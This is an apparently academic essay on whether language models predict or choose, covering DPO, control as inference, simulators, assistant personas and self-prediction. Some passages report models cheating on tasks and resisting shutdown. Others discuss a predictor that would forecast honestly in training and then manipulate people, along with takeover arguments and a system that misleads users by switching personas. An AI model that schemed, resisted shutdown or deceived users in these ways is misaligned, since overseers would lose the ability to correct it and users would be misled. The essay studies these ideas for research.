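If the reference gives every option some probability, any policy that does the same is the best policy for some reward. This is the most direct support for the view that prediction and choice are one calculation, because it lets us write down a reward for any such predictor.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this into a training method. They began with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, in which the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

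exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Only the difference between the rewards matters here, so the constant, which would take a great deal of computation to find for a language model, cancels out. They replaced each reward with β ln(π/π₀) and trained the language model directly on the comparisons, using log loss. This removed the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as the standard reinforcement-learning approach in summarising and simple dialogue.

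The method trains a model to produce better answers by having it predict which answers people prefer. Suppose the reference model writes two answers equally often, and 73% of people prefer the first. That corresponds to a reward difference of about 1. With β = 1, the trained model writes the first answer 73% of the time, as often as people prefer it. With β = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1, over 99.99%. Training on the same comparisons can therefore produce a forecast of human opinion or something close to a firm choice, depending on the value of β the developer sets.

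A year later, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extended the argument from whole answers to individual tokens. In reinforcement learning, the optimal Q-function gives the total reward to expect from taking an action and then continuing in the best way. They proved that any language model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, form the optimal Q-function for some reward on tokens, provided that the best way to continue is judged by randomness as well as reward. This holds even for a model that has never had any reward training.

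The researchers also checked whether these hidden rewards look sensible in a model trained on people's comparisons of summaries. In one example, they took a summary of a Reddit post about an entry-level job offer with a salary of 38,000 and changed it to say 250,000 and a management position. The implied token rewards changed at both errors and stayed similar elsewhere. They also searched for answers with a higher overall probability by keeping five partial answers instead of one, which raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10–15%. Wider searches produced very long summaries and did worse. The salary example is only one illustration, but the search result suggests that the implied reward tracks real differences in quality, at least when the search is not too wide.

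### Looking ahead one token at a time

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that a next-token predictor can in principle take account of where an action leads, despite the common objection that it only scores the next word. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score R and a probability proportional to exp(R). The best policy under the regularised objective has this form, with R equal to the reward plus the logarithm of the reference probability. They proved that every energy-based model of this kind corresponds to a next-token model with exactly the same probabilities for complete responses.

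The next-token model manages this by including the future in each token's score:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y).

Here s is the text so far, y is a possible next token, r is the immediate reward for y, and V is the *soft value* of everything that could follow. Computing V means taking the exponential of each possible next token's score, adding these exponentials and taking the logarithm of the sum. The result is close to the highest score when that score is much higher than the others.

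Suppose a response can begin with "Buy" or "Hold". The two possible endings after "Buy" score 3 and 0, while both endings after "Hold" score 2. The soft value of "Buy" is ln(e³ + e⁰) = 3.05, and that of "Hold" is ln(e² + e²) = 2.69. A correct next-token model therefore begins with "Buy" 59% of the time. Neither opening word has any reward of its own, so the model must take the endings into account before writing them.

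Blondel and colleagues also showed that the two kinds of model reach the same minimum log loss when nothing limits the functions they can learn. This implies that any short-sightedness in a next-token model comes from failing to reach that minimum, although some researchers attribute it to the training objective itself. The result may be of limited use in practice, because the network has to learn to estimate the soft values, which depend on every possible future, from only the preceding text. Converting whole-response scores into next-token scores directly takes computation that grows exponentially with length, and the experiments that confirmed the theory used tiny artificial language models.

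For a predictor trained only on text, the simplest reward that fits is the log probability of each token, so the "value" of a continuation measures how well it matches the training data. Such a model could plan several sentences ahead to write a typical story about an investor losing everything.

### Choosing as a kind of inference

The Bayesian reading comes from an older programme, control as inference, which *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) sets out in full. The method adds an imaginary event, "this step was optimal", to the model of the world and gives it probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward. Since a probability can't exceed 1, rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest possible reward from each one ensures this. The agent chooses what to do by assuming that every step was optimal and using Bayes' rule to infer which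 actions were probably taken. This makes planning a prediction problem that standard prediction algorithms can solve.

This works exactly when the result of each action is certain. Otherwise, it favours actions that could do well by luck, as Decision Transformer did when given a high target return. For example, a model might choose between a sure 50 dollars and a 10% chance of 100 dollars, with β = 10 and a reference that gives the sure money 70% and the gamble 30%. Applying the method to the dollars actually won gives the gamble a probability of 86%, although it is worth only 10 dollars on average.

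Levine's remedy is to hold the probabilities of events in the world at their true values and let only the policy change. The method then uses the average payoff of each action, and the probability of choosing the gamble falls to 0.8%. This restores choice by expected value, but the method no longer simply conditions on success, a departure Levine calls "a bit unsatisfying". The change also affects the argument that the tasks are the same, because somebody has to specify which parts of the situation the agent controls, and a record of which things usually occur together doesn't contain that information.

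O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, raise a separate objection, that the resulting "posterior" is not what the agent should believe about which action is best. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal chances. All the others give slightly less than 1. An agent with many rounds ahead should try the unknown action once, because doing so loses at most 3 and shows which action is best. But the unknown action's average reward is 0, so with 100 actions and β = 1, the formula gives it a probability of about 0.4%, although the chance that it is best is 50%. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a small modification to account for the agent's uncertainty fixes the problem, so the objection applies to the popular version and not to every attempt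 to treat choice as inference.

*Active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience, represents preferences as probabilities of outcomes. An agent that wants to be warm has a model in which it is probably warm, and it acts to make the world fit that model. In Korbak and colleagues' description, the agent is a model that generates behaviour, and acting well means minimising divergence from a desired distribution.

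Any utility function can be put in this form by making the desired probability of each outcome proportional to exp(U/β). But matching a distribution differs slightly from maximising expected utility, because minimising the divergence also favours more varied outcomes. With β = 10 and utility equal to dollars, a sure 50 dollars scores 5. An even chance of 98 dollars or nothing is worth only 49 dollars on average, but it scores 5.59, because its unpredictability adds 0.69 to the 4.9 from expected utility. This difference shrinks as β falls. Full versions of the theory contain further terms, such as one for gaining information.

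### What a recovered reward tells us

The trouble with running the formula backwards is that it always succeeds. For the 70/30 predictor and a reference that gives both options equal probability,

r(A) − r(B) = β ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85β.

This method makes the predictor appear to prefer A by 8.5 dollars if β is 10, although the predictor only reports a frequency. The same method would imply that a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain prefers rain.

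Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give the economist's version of this result. Sampling from a language model is mathematically identical to adding a particular kind of random noise to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. This is a random utility model in which the logits are the utilities. However, the proof covers every token in every passage, including the year in a timestamp, and few people would conclude that a model prefers a year because it gives that year a high logit.

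The recovered reward also depends on the reference. If we use the 70/30 predictor as its own reference, its preference for A disappears. The policy that takes B 54% of the time appears to value B at 10 dollars more than A with the 70/30 reference, but at only 1.5 dollars more with an even one. Both figures use β = 10, and doubling β doubles every such difference.

Even with β and the reference fixed, many rewards give the same policy. Adding a million to the reward of every possible answer to one prompt doesn't change the policy, which depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. We therefore can't tell from a model's answers which of two conversations it prefers. Even more rewards give the same policy when they are assigned to tokens, because one can add any amount to a token's reward and subtract it from the rewards of the tokens that follow, as long as the total for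 each complete answer stays the same up to a constant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function is fixed except for its zero point and unit, so it contains much more information.

A reward on tokens need not be a utility over states of the world either. In the token-level account, the situation is the text so far and an action adds one token to it. Mathematically, "B" and "the second option" can have different rewards even though they lead to the same payment. A purchase order has the same reward whether the company then thrives or goes bankrupt, unless the text later records the outcome.

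Defenders have good answers to some of this. The freedom in the reward doesn't harm training, because all the equivalent rewards lead to the same policy and the same predicted comparisons. Economists face similar problems when they infer people's utilities from choices, and they don't conclude that people have no utilities. For a model that has gone through reward training, the developer has the reference model and knows β, so comparing the trained model with the reference shows what the training favoured. This is why the salary example is informative, unlike the 0.85β.

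For a model with an unknown history, the recovered reward has to pass janus's test and predict new choices. Suppose someone explains the 54% for B with β = 10, a 70/30 reference and rewards equal to average dollars. If B's prize rises from 100 to 120 dollars and the reference stays the same, the explanation predicts 79%, which could turn out to be wrong. The explanation should also hold under changes that don't affect the payoffs, such as swapping the labels. Buchanan and Foster point out that a ranking within a single prompt is automatically transitive because logits are numbers, so only comparisons across separate prompts can test transitivity.

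But no single answer can both predict people and choose actions well. The policy with β = 10 predicts people less well than the original predictor, with an average log loss of 0.73 instead of 0.61, and it earns 4.6 dollars less than always taking B. Someone who knows the rewards and β can still recover the forecast from the policy by dividing the odds of B by e, which brings them back to 3:7. As β approaches zero, the probability of A becomes too small to measure, and the forecast can't be recovered unless the system has kept a copy of the predictor.

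## The view that a text predictor can contain a chooser

People who hold the two-level view think a model can both predict well and choose well, because it predicts text and the characters in that text make the choices.

### The simulator and the character

janus's *Simulators* supplied the vocabulary. The *simulator* is the trained model, and a *simulacrum* is something that the generated text portrays, such as a lawyer, a chess player or a helpful assistant. The simulator resembles the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without wanting any of it. janus also proposed that a predictor can imitate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of its own abilities. A model can therefore write a grandmaster's moves and a beginner's without itself wanting to win or lose.

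*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a proposal for AI systems that people can correct and shut down, draws the distinction in terms of behaviour. Text can be directed at a goal, for example when it sets out an investor's plan and follows it step by step, but this doesn't show that the model has the investor's goal. A model with that goal would distort some of its predictions to bring it about, even in passages where no character wanted it. The distinction is only limited reassurance, because a dangerous plan does the same harm when somebody follows it, whether the goal belongs to the text or the model.

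A user can select a character through the prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a language model as a predictor with an internal picture of the world and of the "cameras" that record it. For text, the camera is the process by which people write about events and developers collect and filter the writing. A prompt supplies words that the camera has recorded, and the model infers what sort of world would have produced them. The inference can run backwards in time. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there today. In the same way, the prompt "after twenty years as an actuary, she" raises the probability that her next choice will follow expected value.

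However, users can condition the model only on words, not on whether those words are true. A sentence that introduces a brilliant investor is also evidence about the kind of text it appears in, which may be advertising.

Given a high target return, Decision Transformer selected a gamble with a poor average return. Conditioning on a character avoids this problem. For example, a description of an actuary leads the model to select the better action. The problem returns if the prompt adds that the actuary came home with the gamble's top prize.

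The account also assumes, as janus argues, that a pure predictor won't act to make the world easier to predict unless it is predicting an agent that would.

### A saver, an actuary and one lottery

Take the earlier choice between a sure 50 dollars (A) and a 0.6 chance of 100 dollars (B). Suppose three quarters of the people in the training text are cautious savers with square-root utility, who do better with A. The rest are actuaries who value every dollar equally and do better with B. Everybody picks their better option 90% of the time and slips otherwise. The probability of A is then

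0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

So the familiar 70/30 forecast can come from a population in which nobody chooses 70/30. What the passage says about the person changes the forecast:

| What the passage contains | Probability that the person is a saver | Best prediction for "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| A description of a cautious saver | 1 | 0.90 |
| A description of an actuary | 0 | 0.10 |
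| One earlier choice of A | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| One earlier choice of B | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A model that had only memorised the overall frequency would give 0.70 in every row and miss the effect of new payoffs. A saver with square-root utility prefers B once the prize passes about 139 dollars, while an actuary prefers B from about 83 dollars. If the prize rises to 150 dollars, the forecast probability that the saver chooses A should drop from 90% to 10%. To get this right for amounts that never appeared in its training text, the model needs something equivalent to an expected-utility calculation with the saver's utilities, and in this sense a predictor can contain a chooser. Real savers don't all switch at 139 dollars, so the best calculation for predicting them would be noisier than this one.

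The model can write "I'd rather have the sure money" for the saver and "I'd take the gamble" for the actuary without contradicting itself, just as a novelist can. A contradiction would have to come from a single speaker, such as an actuary who says that every dollar counts equally and then takes the 50 dollars. Even then the prediction may be sound, because people often say one thing and do another, and an accurate predictor should reproduce that mismatch as often as it occurs.

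Anyone who tests a model for consistency therefore has to keep the character fixed. Suppose savers always say they prefer safety and actuaries always say they prefer the higher average. Within one conversation, the character's stated preference matches its choice 90% of the time. If a researcher instead asks for the preference and the choice in separate conversations, and the model portrays a new member of the population in each, they match only 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 60% of the time, even though each character is as consistent as before.

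### How post-training selects a character

Chatbots normally start each conversation with a default persona rather than as a random member of the population. *preface to simulacra and simulators*, an essay on janus's early work, describes how developers create this persona. After pretraining, they prompt the model to simulate a chatbot, then use rewards and punishments to make that persona the default.

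*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives Anthropic's version of this account. It holds that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training refines one of them, called the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. This would explain *emergent misalignment*, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests and it began to express a desire to harm people. Somebody who slips vulnerabilities into other people's code is more likely to be malicious in general. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not have this effect, presumably because writing it showed only obedience. The reward formula from the previous section predicts neither result, because it doesn't specify how training on some prompts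 changes behaviour on others.

By the same reasoning, post-training can leave a character's motives undetermined. If developers always reward choosing B in the lottery, they may get a character who maximises money or one who enjoys risk. The two behave identically until the prize falls to 80 dollars, when the money-maximiser takes A and the risk-lover still takes B.

*the void* (2025), an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, is mainly about how underspecified the assistant character is. When developers first asked models to continue dialogues with a helpful AI assistant, the training text contained no such assistants, so the models had to fill in most of the character. Later models could draw on what people had since written about chatbots. In the discussion of the essay, one reader points out that many characters would behave well throughout training, including some deceptive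 ones. Another doubts that the character a model ends up with is simply the one its developers described. Models sometimes cheat on tasks or resist shutdown, even though the assistant says it wouldn't resist when asked about it.

The character can also change during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity for many character types and mapped how the types relate. One direction in this map tracks how far a model is acting as the Assistant. When the researchers pushed the activity away from the Assistant end, models seemed to forget that they were AI systems. Marks and colleagues note that the direction already exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can also move a model away from the Assistant end, and *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training only "loosely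 tethers" models to it. A mismatch between what a model says early in a conversation and what it chooses later may therefore come from a change of character.

Training may cause some mismatches. A researcher told Understanding AI, a newsletter, that developers train some assistants to deny having preferences, although their choices seem to reveal some. This tension might make a model more likely to slip into another character, but this is speculation. nostalgebraist reports in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants seem less coherent as models become more capable. If that impression is right, treating "the Assistant" as one chooser with one set of preferences will work less well for newer models.

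Agreement within each character isn't always enough either. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray Alice as a liar, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, neither character lies, but the system as a whole still misleads the user.

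### Does the predictor pursue goals of its own?

The switch from Alice to Bob needs some mechanism outside both characters. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how much such mechanisms do. On the operating-system view, the model only runs the simulation, and every goal belongs to a character. On the *shoggoth* view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the router view, a simple mechanism selects characters in a way that serves some goal, such as keeping users engaged, even if no character has that goal.

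The theoretical argument for goals inside a predictor starts from the difficulty of prediction. A predictor has limited computation, so it has to choose what to compute, and choosing well means aiming at an accurate forecast. Rules of thumb fail on hard problems, while a system that works out how to reach its goals can handle many kinds of problem. Training for accuracy might therefore favour a *consequentialist*, a system that selects actions by their consequences. Such a system might also infer that it could predict better with more computers or a more predictable world.

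Critics reply that developers fit predictors to text that already exists. If people followed published forecasts, announcing a 99% chance of A would lead 99% of them to take A, and average log loss on their choices would fall from 0.61 to 0.06. But recorded choices don't respond to forecasts, so training pushes the forecast back towards 70%.

Supporters answer that a clever enough system wouldn't have to learn to influence people by trial and error. It could forecast honestly during training and start influencing people afterwards, with the same training loss as an honest predictor. Critics reply that a system that forecasts honestly during training and then crashes would also have the same loss, so equal loss doesn't explain why training would produce the scheming system in particular. Training also changes a model in small steps. A half-competent schemer would sometimes wrongly conclude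 that training was over and make a worse prediction, and the next update would remove some of its scheming. For models trained only on recorded text, the critics have the better argument, though it depends on how training finds solutions, which nobody understands well.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would wipe out humanity. In one, a subroutine that directs the predictor's attention seizes the world's resources to do its job better. They reply that, to do this, the subroutine would need beliefs about what its actions affect, and the simplest belief that fits its experience is that its actions affect only the computation behind the current prediction. The subroutine may know a great deal about the Earth, but that knowledge doesn't include what would have happened if it had acted differently.

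They also reject the argument that a model able to simulate human planning must contain a dangerous planner. A planner needs a goal, a set of available actions and an account of what those actions do. To predict what a woman buying computer parts will do, a model may have to plan her emails, but the plan is only a pattern in memory and nothing sends the emails. People are also a little lazy when they plan, so a planner that would start by taking over the world would not help predict them.

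They answer the honest-until-deployment argument by saying that a hidden planner would do nothing during training except approve the output of the part that imitates people. Training should therefore put the planner's parameters to better use or replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

These rebuttals do not refute the two-level view, since Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may compute plans for the people it imitates. They deny that those plans would be aimed at the world outside the computation, but that distinction matters less when software carries out whatever the character writes. If a trading program executes the actuary's orders, it trades real money to serve the actuary's goals, even if the predictor has no goals. Cohen and Hutter's argument also covers only imitators, and they think it is reasonable to worry about agents trained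 to maximise reward.

One reason to treat the two kinds of system differently is how soon a reward follows an action. In a game that takes thousands of moves to score, a good player makes nearly every move to set up something later. During pretraining, a predictor is scored at every token and gains nothing from making a worse prediction now to help a later one. It may still look ahead, as with the soft values in the previous section, but only to improve the current prediction.

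Calling the training "reinforcement learning" doesn't change this. Developers could train the same predictor, inefficiently, by rewarding each prediction. They could also train a predictor to pursue means to ends by making it collect clues and get past guards before it could submit a forecast. Post-training falls between these cases. When developers score a whole answer, its early tokens become partly a means to a good ending, and tasks that take hours at a computer involve much longer chains of means and ends. If this argument is right, goal-directed calculation should increase as developers train models on longer tasks. Marks and colleagues likewise expect much more post-training to create more room for goals outside any character, though they hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

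### Where the preferences are

If the two-level view is right, a model's choices should change with the character and follow that character's utilities when the payoffs change, as with the saver's switch at 139 dollars. The preferences should disappear when the model writes text that isn't the character's. Inside the model, the same mechanisms should produce different characters' choices, with results that depend on the character.

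If prediction and choice were separate tasks inside the model, the mechanisms behind the Assistant's choices would probably be of little use in producing other characters' choices. Supporters of the single-formula view could account for each character's choices by assigning that character a separate reward, but this explains little unless the rewards also predict new choices.

Some simple observations fit the view that a model is a predictor with a character inside it. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, and wrote no poem. In their experience, post-trained models outside a dialogue usually write much like models that have only had pretraining.

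Their coin-flip test gave a different result. They wrote a user message that promised one task for heads and another for tails, and stopped it just before the result of the flip. In one version, heads meant a probability problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, which also swapped the sides of the coin, it favoured the side tied to the task it preferred. The same model before post-training usually gave each side about 50%.

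This result counts against a strict version of the two-level view, because the Assistant wasn't speaking and a good predictor should treat a coin as fair. The reward formula doesn't explain the result, since developers score what the Assistant writes, not what users write. The model itself may have acquired the preferences. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes, or that the model may have learned to expect stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

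Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked inside two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and calculated a utility for each task from the choices. They then trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, to predict those utilities. On new tasks its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match, and 0 is none.)

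The researchers trained the probe on the Assistant's choices, then applied it while the model was prompted to play other characters. An evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the Assistant's preferences should have had a slightly negative correlation with the evil character's. The actual correlation was +0.24. Across seven characters, a probe trained on any one of them predicted the preferences of each of the others better than the similarity of their utilities would suggest.

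Gilg and colleagues also changed Gemma's activity directly, adding the probe's direction to one task in a pair and subtracting it from the other. Across six prompted characters, the chance that the model chose a given task rose from about 5% when they subtracted the direction from that task to about 95% when they added it. On open-ended prompts, the same intervention made the evil character more evil but did not make the Assistant measurably more evil. So Gemma seems to mark options as attractive in the same way across characters, while the character determines which options it marks. They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters, which is some evidence against the shoggoth view.

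The sharing is only partial, however, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil character's utilities. The probe also separates true statements from false ones, so it may track something broader than preference. The experiment used choices between tasks, not gambles, so it doesn't show that any character calculates expected utility.

The results for Qwen were weaker too. The researchers couldn't control its choices in the same way. When they compared the Assistant with a sadistic character created by further training instead of a prompt, probes trained on one predicted almost nothing about the other. They suggest that a smaller model such as Gemma may have to represent every character's preferences in a shared space, while a larger one can represent them separately.

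## Whether a system can predict its own choice while making it

A model that contains both a predictor and a chooser will eventually have to forecast its own choices. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, think no agent can sensibly do this while still choosing. Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) illustrates it with a diner deciding between red and white wine. The diner's friends may give red a probability of 2/3, and the diner may have done the same the day before. But on this view, the diner shouldn't assign red a probability at all while making the decision.

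Levi (2007) calls this the strong thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. His weak thesis is only that a chooser must regard every option as a serious possibility.

### The betting argument

Decision theorists often measure probabilities with bets. If someone considers 70 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, the theorists take that person's probability of rain to be 0.7. Spohn argued in 1977 that this method does not work for the probabilities of a person's own acts.

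The money-maximising chooser from the earlier example can have a sure 50 dollars (A) or a gamble worth 60 on average (B). Someone now offers it a bet that pays a prize if it takes A. Taking A with the bet is worth 50 plus the prize minus the price of the bet, so the chooser accepts whenever the prize exceeds the price by more than 10 dollars. It will pay up to 20 dollars for a prize of 30, which suggests a probability of 0.67, and up to 90 for a prize of 100, which suggests 0.9. For a prize of 10 it will pay nothing. The price depends on what the chooser can gain, so none of these numbers can be treated as the probability of A.

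Levi instead considers a bet that the chooser will take B, the better option. The chooser will pay anything up to the full prize for this bet, because it can take B and collect. If betting rates are probabilities, the chooser must be certain that it will take B. By the weak thesis, A is then no longer an option, so a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the chooser has probabilities for A and B.

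Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), objects that being willing to bet on an act and then perform it is different from being willing to take the bet on its own. Someone who doubts that they will go through with the act may well refuse the bet on its own. Levi answers that a person with such doubts doesn't fully control the act, so it isn't one of their options. This answer is consistent, but it protects the thesis by restricting it to people who always do what they choose.

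Hájek rejects the link between bets and probabilities altogether. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it, because the bet would keep him awake. A bet on one's own choice interferes in the same way. He also finds gaps in the rest of Levi's argument. Someone who is certain to choose rationally may still need time to work out which option is rational, and someone who is certain to choose the red wine is still able to choose the white.

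These replies seem to me to refute the strong conclusion of the betting argument, because showing that bets are a bad measure doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

Levi himself concedes that a deliberating agent could have probabilities for its options without contradiction. His considered claim is that they would be useless.

### What remains of the thesis

Part of that claim still holds, and Joyce (2002), one of Levi's critics, accepts it. In *Levi on causal decision theory*, he argues that agents need beliefs about their own decisions, because those beliefs help bring the acts about. But he also holds that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always fallacious. A 90% chance that the chooser will take A does not make A worth more than 50 dollars.

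Liu and Price (2019) conclude in *Heart of DARCness* that Joyce and Levi agree on the main point and differ over what to call deliberation. Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. When the owner asks whether the guest will have toast this morning, the guest thinks about toast and decides, but if she asks about tomorrow, the guest can consult the record of past breakfasts. A guest who used that record to answer about today would be treating themselves as a stranger whose behaviour needs explaining.

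Hájek objects that the thesis makes probabilities vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, which the usual rules for updating beliefs don't allow. Liu and Price reply that anyone who needs time to think has such gaps. If Miss Marple was 75% sure that the butler did it and is now considering new evidence, the 75% is out of date and she hasn't replaced it yet. They also imagine two machines that choose at random. One tosses an internal coin and can estimate the result during the toss. The other has to unplug its processor and toss that, so it can't estimate anything until the processor is plugged back in. Whether a machine can forecast a choice while making it therefore depends partly on how it is built.

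A language model resembles the machine with the internal coin. Just before it writes "A" or "B", it has a probability for each. With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, it writes each with that probability, so its forecast of its next token is correct by construction. This doesn't hold under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Someone who accepts the strong thesis has to accept that the model has these probabilities, but can deny that they are beliefs.

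A system has a stronger reason to predict its later acts than to predict the choice it is making now. Philosophers discuss the case of Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. Suppose that accepting the review and writing it is worth 100, accepting and not writing it is worth 0, and declining is worth 60. He should accept if he would reliably write it, but if he writes only half the reviews he accepts, accepting has an expected value of 50 and he should decline. A system that predicts its own later steps from records of how people usually behave could wrongly expect to procrastinate as the professor does, and so decline tasks that it would have finished.

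Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), argues that Hájek refutes some poor arguments but overlooks the most plausible version of the view, which concerns evidence about what one is likely to do. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) rejects a blanket ban on using such evidence, but holds that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do still matters somewhat for people who fall short. Hieronymi, in *Prediction and Decision* (2026), thinks philosophers should first study cases in which people predict they will do what they have strong reason to do. The dispute over later acts remains open, but there is a strong case against treating the probability of a present act as a reason to do it.

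Accuracy is also limited. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) argues that an agent's act can be unpredictable even with complete information about the agent and no randomness in how it chooses. An agent might read a forecast of its choice, then take A if the forecast gives A less than an even chance and B otherwise. It would take A if the forecast for A were 0.3, and B if it were 0.7. No forecast this agent reads can be accurate, whether an observer or the agent makes it.

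### When an act counts as evidence

A system's forecast of its own act can also distort its other beliefs. Suppose two hypotheses, H1 and H2, are equally likely, and the system's act does not affect the result under either. Under H1, the system takes act 1 with probability 0.9, and the result is good with probability 0.8. Under H2, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2.

If the system takes act 1 and updates on that fact in the ordinary way, Bayes' rule gives

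P(H1 | act 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The probability of a good result is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. After act 2, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. This calculation is called *conditioning*. *Intervening* means working out what follows if something outside the model sets the act. The act then gives no information about which hypothesis is true, so the probability of each hypothesis stays at 0.5, and the probability of a good result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 for either act.

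The difference can change the choice. Suppose a good result is worth 100 dollars and act 1 costs 10.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good result, conditioning | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Expected value after cost | 64 | 26 |
| Chance of a good result, intervening | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected value after cost | 40 | 50 |

The expected-utility formula in the opening section used the probability of each outcome "on the supposition" that the chooser takes the action. Evidential decision theory takes this to mean conditioning, so it recommends act 1. Causal decision theory tells agents to promote good outcomes, even by acts that are bad news about things they don't cause. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes its rule as

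U(a) = Σ P(K) × u(a, K),

where each K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. P(K) doesn't change with the act, so causal decision theory recommends act 2.

But even causal decision theory may need probabilities for acts. As Hájek points out, if acts and hypotheses are linked, a belief about one constrains beliefs about the other. A system that becomes 80% sure of taking act 1, and keeps the links above, must give H1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Here the change raises the value of both acts equally. When a change affects their values differently, the agent may have to revise its forecast and its preference in turn until they settle, as in the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation. This counts against Levi's claim that such probabilities are useless, but not against Joyce's narrower point.

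An outside observer who sees the system take act 1 should assign probability 0.74 to a good result. Whether the system should reason the same way depends on why the act and the result are correlated.

Sometimes an action predicts an outcome when other people take it but not when the system does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices learns, correctly, that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. If the model then has to choose without being told, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is still 0.5. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the expert had been told where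 it was, and the model has not been. If someone tells the model where the prize is, conditioning on its choice and intervening on it give the same answer.

The link is real when two copies of the same program play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets nothing. If the other copy cooperates with fixed probability q, defecting is worth 4q + 1 and cooperating is worth 3q, so causal decision theory always recommends defecting. If the copies make the same choice with probability r, evidential decision theory values cooperating at 3r and defecting at 5 − 4r, so it recommends cooperating when r is above about 0.71. Both theories allow that the copies will probably act alike, but only evidential decision theory treats this as a reason to cooperate.

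### Sequence models that learn from their own outputs

The prize-or-frog mistake gets worse when a system acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. Their model had to imitate an expert who knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model had a correct description of how the expert behaves but didn't know which arm was best.

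When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it drifted to a wrong arm in two of three runs of 20 rounds. In one of them it pulled arm 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it mostly pulled the best arm by the end of all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the pattern follows from the probabilities. If arm 3 is best, the chance that the expert pulls it and loses is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If arm 1 is best, that chance is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. A model that treats its pulls as evidence therefore doubles the odds that arm 3, rather than arm 1, is best after a losing pull of arm 3. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the same loss cuts those odds to a third of what they were.

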